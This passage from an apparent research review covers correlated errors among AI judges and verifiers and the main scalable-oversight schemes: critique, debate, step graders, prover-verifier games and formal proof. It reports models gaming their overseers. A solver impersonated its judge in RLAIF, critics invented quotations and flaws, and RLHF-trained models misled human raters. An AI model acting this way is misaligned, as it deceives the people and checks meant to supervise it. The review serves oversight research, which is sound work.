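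All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues accounted for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as right, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version. Shared mistakes could produce this pattern without any preference for a familiar style. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

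More recent studies show that errors still overlap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MATH-500, all 67 got the same 17 of 330 problems wrong (5.2%). On 79 graduate-level science questions, the models tested all failed on the same 10 (12.7%) when they had to write an answer. When the questions were multiple-choice, at least one model answered each question correctly. Multiple choice gives every model a chance to guess correctly.

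These counts are small, and a faulty answer key would make every model appear to fail. Models that fail on the same problem may also give different wrong answers, and comparing those answers would reveal the disagreement. Voting or choosing between models can't produce a right answer that no model gave, so Chen's figures limit what either method can achieve, but they don't show how often one model would accept another's mistake.

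Chen also proves that we can't determine how often a whole group of models fails together from the errors of each pair. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the problems, and the errors of any two are independent. If all three are independent, they all fail on one problem in eight. But if the third model fails only when exactly one of the others does, they never all fail together. If it fails only when the other two are both right or both wrong, all three fail on one problem in four. The results for any pair are the same in all three cases.

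Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors in a panel of judges. Nine models from seven families decided how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one contradicted the other. Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with the formula

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6.

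All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as its best member (71.8%). However, Kohli counted a verdict as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people, and people disagreed on many of the items. The judges' errors may overlap less on questions with clear answers.

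### A better checker or a more different one?

Even when models from different families have less correlated errors, the practical benefit can be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models from five families judge the same fixed claims. They used probes to read each model's judgement from its internal values, and measured how often two models both accepted a false claim. If the models have false acceptance rates f₁ and f₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, this share is

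f₁f₂ + r√(f₁(1 − f₁)f₂(1 − f₂)).

The first term is the share we would expect if the errors were independent. The second is the effect of correlation.

With one type of probe, the correlation averaged 0.36 between models in the same family and 0.26 between models in different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

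A more accurate verifier can help more than one whose errors are less correlated with the first model's. If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both accept 9.8% of false claims. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving one model's false acceptance rate lowers it to 6.3%.

These results don't directly contradict *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, which found larger gains when the verifier and generator came from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues switched off reasoning and used claims that neither model had written, so they didn't test whether a model repeats its own error when it checks its work. They note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's output. Still, coming from a different developer is weak evidence that a verifier will catch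 errors the generator missed.

The researchers also looked for shared errors without using an answer key. They showed models pairs of statements of which exactly one was true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The test can therefore prove that models share some errors but can't rule out shared errors when it finds none.

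### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Repeated checks seem very effective if their errors are independent. Suppose a verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers, and a system returns an answer only if it passes three independent checks. Then 2.7% of wrong answers get through (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027).

Now suppose that 20% of the wrong answers always pass and the other 80% pass each check with a probability of 12.5%. The false acceptance rate for a single check is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But three checks let through

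0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2%.

The table compares the two cases.

| Number of checks | Wrong answers accepted if checks are independent | Wrong answers accepted if 20% always pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 20.0% |

Later checks are weaker because they run only on answers that passed the earlier ones. Of every 100 wrong answers, 30 pass the first check, and 20 of those 30 will always pass. The second check therefore accepts about 71% of the wrong answers it receives, and the third accepts about 95%. Measuring the verifier once on all 100 answers wouldn't reveal this decline.

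*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by the share of right answers the check accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. If half of the answers are right before any checks, the odds start at 1 to 1. A check that accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones raises the odds to about 3.3 to 1, a second to 11 to 1 and a third to 37 to 1. The share of accepted answers that are wrong therefore shrinks exponentially as checks are added.

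Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, extends this analysis to checks that share errors. Each wrong answer has its own probability a of passing a check. If p is the share of answers that are right before checking, and every right answer passes, then after k checks the share of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p)m),

where m is the average of aᵏ over all wrong answers. The independent case uses the average of a and raises that to the power k instead. This gives too small a number whenever some wrong answers are more convincing than others and there is more than one check.

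If some wrong answers always pass, m cannot fall below their share of all wrong answers. In the example where that share is 20%, if half of all answers are right at the start, at most 83% of accepted answers can be right, however many checks the system runs.

Repeated checks can catch far fewer errors than independent checks would, even if no wrong answer is certain to pass. Han considers a verifier that accepts 30% of wrong answers on average, with a correlation of 0.3 between its verdicts on the same wrong answer. Again, half of the answers are right at the start. After five checks, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong, about 20 times the 0.24% expected from independent checks. After ten checks, 1.8% are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected from independent checks.

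More checks can make accepted answers less reliable, because verifiers also reject right answers. In another of Han's examples, the verifier accepts 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but few right answers are almost certain to pass every check. The share of accepted answers that are right rises from 69% after one check to 79% after five, then falls to 62% after 20. By then, the checks have rejected most of the right answers, while some very convincing wrong ones remain.

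Researchers can measure the correlation by collecting a generator's wrong answers, running the verifier twice on each and counting how often it accepts both times. With a false acceptance rate of 30%, two independent checks would both accept 9% of the wrong answers, compared with 21% in the example where some wrong answers always pass. The wrong answers have to come from the generator that the verifier will be checking, since errors from another source may be easier to catch.

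Two checks can't show whether some errors would pass every time. Han simulated one verifier that always accepted a tenth of the wrong answers and another that accepted the same tenth 97% of the time. The two were almost indistinguishable after five verdicts on each answer, but clearly different after 50. Han tested these methods only on simulated data, so the examples show how badly assuming that checks are independent can mislead, but they don't measure the blind spots of real verifiers.

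## What follows for using AI to oversee AI

If wrong answers that pass one check tend to pass the next, adding more checks of the same kind is a poor way to supervise an AI system. This matters most for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. For example, nobody may have time to read 50,000 lines of code that a model wrote overnight. Most proposed solutions use other AI systems to help, but leave the verdict to a person or a weaker model that people have more reason to trust.

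The table lists four common schemes. Each relies on a sound check at some point.

| Scheme | The check it relies on | What happens if the check only tests compatibility |
|---|---|---|
| Critique models | A person confirms a flaw that a model points out | Invented flaws that sound right count against good answers |
| Debate | A judge tests the claims that two models dispute | The side that sounds better wins |
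| Step-by-step grading | A grader derives each step from the earlier ones | Steps that read like good mathematics pass |
| Training against a model's verdicts | A judge rejects wrong answers even as the generator adapts | The generator learns to write wrong answers that fit |

### Training against a judge

When a task has no answer key, developers can use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which rewards a model whenever a judge model accepts its answer. Zhou's self-play experiment showed that a model can learn to produce answers its judge accepts without becoming more accurate. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested how much a better judge helps. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics, using eight judges in 12 combinations. The judges stayed fixed throughout, had no reference answer, and replied yes or no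 without reasoning.

The table shows some results for the smaller model on 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

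Judges that started out better at telling right answers from wrong ones were generally harder to fool. But even Qwen2.5-7B, the best of them, accepted about half of the wrong answers late in training, up from about a fifth. One solution it accepted had a single wrong step, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Accuracy rose by at most four percentage points in any combination. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judges accepted, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, but the smaller one showed no clear gain. The judges therefore don't fully explain why the smaller model failed to improve, although they do explain its losses under the weaker judges.

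Developers can cheaply test a judge before relying on it. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* had two judges solve four tasks themselves, three times each, which cost about 15 pence for the more expensive judge. That judge solved one task only once, and it had also praised a faulty program for that task. The cheaper judge solved the same task every time and had not been misled by the faulty program. Three attempts per task are very few, but the test measures whether the judge can solve the problem, which is what matters for recomputation.

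### Grading each step

A process reward model is a grader that scores every step of a solution. In principle this makes recomputation easier, because a single step may be small enough to derive in full. But a grader can also learn what good steps usually look like. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that models trained against such graders could earn scores above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

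One remedy is to train the grader on harder errors. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to write errors that the grader would miss, while the grader learned to detect them. A solver using this grader was 3.4 percentage points more accurate than one using the best alternative, and 5.3 points more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of task. The gain on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the grader learned more than the patterns in one generator's errors. It could still have learned to recognize more signs of error instead of learning to derive the steps.

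### Convincing explanations mislead people too

Developers also train models on people's ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that this can teach a model to write wrong answers that convince people.

Explanations might help raters judge answers, since they give raters more to check. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. They divided answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without an explanation. They then measured how accurate raters were with the explanation in each group and averaged the four scores. As with balanced accuracy, guessing scores 50%.

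Three language models supplied most of the ratings, but 19 students also judged answers to 40 competition problems. The students were right 84% of the time without explanations and 81% with them. The study was small, so this is weak evidence that the explanations hurt accuracy, but there is no sign that they helped.

Training that made models more accurate did not make their explanations more useful. In one 8-billion-parameter model, training on preferred and rejected replies made errors harder to spot. Before that training, the explanations helped AI raters catch 72% of the wrong answers they would otherwise have missed, compared with 60% afterwards. More accurate models also tended to write less useful explanations for their wrong answers, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers miss more errors when the generator is strong.

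Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the explanations. Two methods that added information helped raters catch errors. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with others it had written for the same problem, and the new explanation showed any inconsistencies. For factual questions, the new explanation included the results of an outside fact-check. Rephrasing the explanations didn't help, and neither did making the wording reflect how confident the model should be.

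Fact-checking and comparing solutions differ in how independent the added information is. A fact-check can reveal an error that the model would always make, but comparing solutions can't if they all contain that error, as with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

### Pointing out a flaw

A critique lets raters check one alleged mistake instead of searching the whole answer for mistakes. For example, in a problem about choosing two of the first six primes, GPT-4o wrongly claimed that both numbers must be odd for their sum to be even. A verifier may miss this error, but can easily confirm it when a critique offers 2 + 2 as a counterexample.

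*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes an experiment in which model-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But critics also invent flaws, and a rater who checks only whether a criticism sounds right will accept those too, so finding more flaws doesn't by itself show better judgement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites evidence that larger models are better critics but also write answers that are harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether critics will keep up as models improve.

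People can also judge critiques of critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, which Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 46% of the time. People were right 53% of the time when they critiqued its answers, and 56% when they assessed the critiques. However, they had more material on each problem when assessing critiques, so the gain may not come only from criticism being easier to check.

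### Debate before a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers and a judge chooses between them. Training rewards each model for winning, which encourages it to expose flaws in the other's case. The judge needs to check only the point in dispute.

The sum about Jane's apples shows how debate could defeat a compatibility check. The solution "5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples" contains no mismatch. If an opponent objects that 5 + 8 is 13, the judge can't tell which number is right by comparing digits and has to add 5 and 8. The debate doesn't help if the judge instead picks the debater who sounds more confident.

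Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges who couldn't see a text that the debaters could quote from. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the same information as the debaters on several kinds of task, the benefits were smaller and less consistent. Some of the gains in the first study may therefore have come from debaters supplying evidence rather than from judges checking arguments better.

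Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hidden information on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. In debate, the same model also played a critic, who could agree or disagree. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic. In both conditions, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was right.

They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right solutions and identifying wrong ones. They also reviewed the judges' reasoning to see how often a correct verdict included a check of the judge's own. The table shows the gain from debate in percentage points and how often the judges checked for themselves.

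| Debater and judge | Task | Gain | Own check in consultancy | Own check in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

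Debate helped only in the first three pairs. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first pair was 7.3 points.) In these pairs, the judge checked the critic's claims, and the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the rate of rejecting correct solutions changed little. In the last two pairs, the judge checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise the critic's view as testimony.

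The critics in the last two pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from their critiques. With only five pairs, the experiment can't separate the effect of a weak critic from that of a judge that doesn't check.

The successful pairs give some reason for optimism. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself, yet it benefited from a critic. A critic can point to an inconsistency in a proposed puzzle solution, or to an input that makes a program fail, and the judge can confirm the error without solving the problem. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

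Having judges discuss an answer has worked less well. In *SLMJury* (2026), no group of small models that discussed an answer judged it better than the group's strongest member did alone. The best panel of three that voted without discussion was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

### People as debate judges

The evidence on people is also mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy version, where a single model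 argued for one statement, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The gain from debate may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below 50% accuracy because many participants held a false belief about the topic. Someone who gave up that belief and guessed would reach 50%. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so it had less room to gain in this way.

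In the same study, models acting as judges did not consistently benefit. When no one tried to give the models a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that debate raised accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. But debate's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. In many experiments, the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A capable model that can choose its own answer is usually right, so trusting it is hard to beat. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used this stricter comparison with human judges, and none of the oversight methods it tested did better than trusting the model.

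Style can also sway human judges when the facts stay the same. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or an early framing of the case. These techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

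The experiment wasn't large enough to show which techniques worked. The researchers also kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one model judge, so an average debater's style would probably have less effect. But training a debater to win would push it toward the arguments that sway judges.

### What happens when debaters train to win

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In ordinary RLAIF, which they also ran, the model wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. In debate, the same model also played a critic, and the judge saw the critique before voting. If the judge accepted the solution in six of its eight votes, for example, the solver's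 reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's rewards rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge kept working through the solutions step by step, and accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers used the answer key as the reward.

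The small difference in peak accuracy matters less than the stability. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy starts to fall, so they don't know when to stop training.

But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every debate by writing more, so the researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words. They also tested a weaker judge, with its hidden reasoning switched off and its replies limited to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic invented quotations and claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply made the weak judge more reliable. This result differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, but they did not train their debaters.

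Debate may also save the judge less work than its supporters hope. A solution can contain a flawed step and still end in the right answer, so a judge that has to rule on the answer may need to derive it even after the critic has exposed the flaw.

In a further experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic model for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model could learn to classify solutions accurately. A model that can locate the error in a solution may still be unable to convince a weaker judge of it.

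### Proposing an error, then validating it

A verifier can also look for errors without an opponent. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, separate finding an error from confirming it:

1. A model splits the solution into smaller and smaller parts and looks for errors in the whole solution and in each part.
2. A validator receives the problem, the full solution and one proposed error. It decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
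3. The system repeats the second step for every proposed error and rejects the solution if the validator finds any of them serious often enough.

The aim is to save experts' time without losing the rare correct solutions, so the researchers compared methods at settings where each rejects at most 5% of correct solutions. The table shows each method's false acceptance rate with gpt-oss-120b on university-level competition problems (Putnam100) and research problems (FirstProof-Eval).

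| Method | Competition problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among repeated verdicts on the whole solution | 62% | 64% |
| Propose and validate | 30% | 42% |
| Propose and validate, with a trained validator | 10% | 38% |

If p is the share of solutions that are right, c the correct acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate, experts have to read

1 + (1 − p)f / (pc)

solutions for every right one they find. Suppose that one solution in ten is right and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones. With the competition figures, experts would have to read 6.8 solutions for each right one after voting, 3.8 after proposing and validating errors, and 2.0 with the trained validator. These figures assume that the system already has the right threshold for rejection. In practice, someone has to estimate it from a sample of solutions.

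The method also found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints and helped resolve three open conjectures in mathematics. Experts have confirmed the proofs.

This design ties each rejection to a specific error, but it doesn't require similar evidence to accept a solution. A wrong solution passes if its real flaw is never proposed, or if the validator wrongly dismisses that flaw. That may be why the method still accepted about 40% of wrong solutions to the research problems.

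### Writing solutions that a weaker model can check

Another approach is to change how models write their solutions. In a prover-verifier game, a prover learns to write correct solutions that convince a weaker verifier. A sneaky prover tries to get wrong solutions past the same verifier, which learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The goal is a verifier that accepts the prover's correct solutions (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution, however cleverly written (soundness).

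This can make the prover less accurate. In a 2024 experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, a model trained this way solved about 60% of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They called the loss a "legibility tax".

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by training a solver only to be correct, then training a translator to rewrite its solutions for the verifier without changing the answers. The solver was correct 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were correct 56.9% of the time. The same kind of model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game was correct only 22.3% of the time.

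The comparison may overstate the tax, because the ordinary prover couldn't reason before writing its proof. The models were also small and several years old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. Training required the correct answers, so the method works only where someone already has them, unless the skill carries over to other problems. Soundness covers every possible wrong solution, but the verifier trains only on those the sneaky translator finds.

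### Running code

A verifier can use a program for the parts of a check that it tends to get wrong. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that runs Python as it checks. It works forwards through a solution to see whether each step follows, then backwards from the answer to see whether the answer satisfies the problem's conditions.

When this verifier chose the best of 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, it chose correctly 79.0% of the time. The model it was built on, reasoning without tools, did so 72.4% of the time, and the best step-by-step grader did so 70.2% of the time. But on GSM8K the step-by-step grader did better than the verifier (95.4% compared with 93.3%). The researchers both added Python and changed the training, so the comparison doesn't show how much running code contributed.

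Python will reliably find that 5 + 8 is 13, whatever the solution claims, but it runs only the calculation that the verifier requests. If the verifier accepts GPT-4o's claim that both primes must be odd, a program can correctly count 25 combinations and confirm the wrong answer. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) describes a similar failure in which a checker passed all 42 of its own tests, but the model it was checking sent it the wrong subproblems.

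Yin proposes that a source of truth counts as independent only if its errors aren't linked to those of the system being checked. By this standard, the result of running a program can qualify, but another language model's answer can't.

### Formal proof

Formal proof does the most to stop verification from depending on plausibility. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. It rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it or how convincing it looks.

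The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people intended. For example, subtraction in Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that x − 5 = 0 has a solution below 5, even though that claim is false in ordinary arithmetic. As Yin points out, when a language model translates a claim into formal language, the kernel checks the proof, but the model still wrote the statement being proved.

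Someone must therefore compare the formal statement with the original claim. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, since a theorem that takes a few lines to state may need thousands of lines to prove. But a reader who only checks whether the two seem compatible may accept a familiar-looking definition that is slightly wrong, just as people accept Moses in place of Noah.

### When weak checks add up

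Some checks are designed so that their errors are independent, unlike those of repeated verdicts by one model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies what a person with limited time can establish with such checks when a powerful model supplies the argument.

One example is Freivalds' test of whether C is the product of two large tables of numbers, A and B. The verifier chooses a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion. A wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/2. If the verifier runs the test five times with a new random list each time, that falls to at most 1/32. The model that supplied C can't raise these limits by making a wrong answer look more plausible.

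Random checks are much weaker when a fault affects only one small part of the work. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 50 requirements and breaks one of them. Checking one requirement at random finds the broken one 2% of the time, and ten such checks still miss it about 82% of the time. An opponent with a reason to point it out would help far more, because the organiser could then confirm the fault with a single check.

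People also make mistakes when checking claims. Someone who does each of five checks correctly 98% of the time, and rejects a claim if any check fails, could wrongly reject up to about 10% of true claims. Splitting one large check into several small ones is therefore worthwhile only if the small ones are easier by enough to offset these errors.

Dividing an argument into small steps doesn't by itself give the guarantee that random tests give. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they often disagreed about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable.
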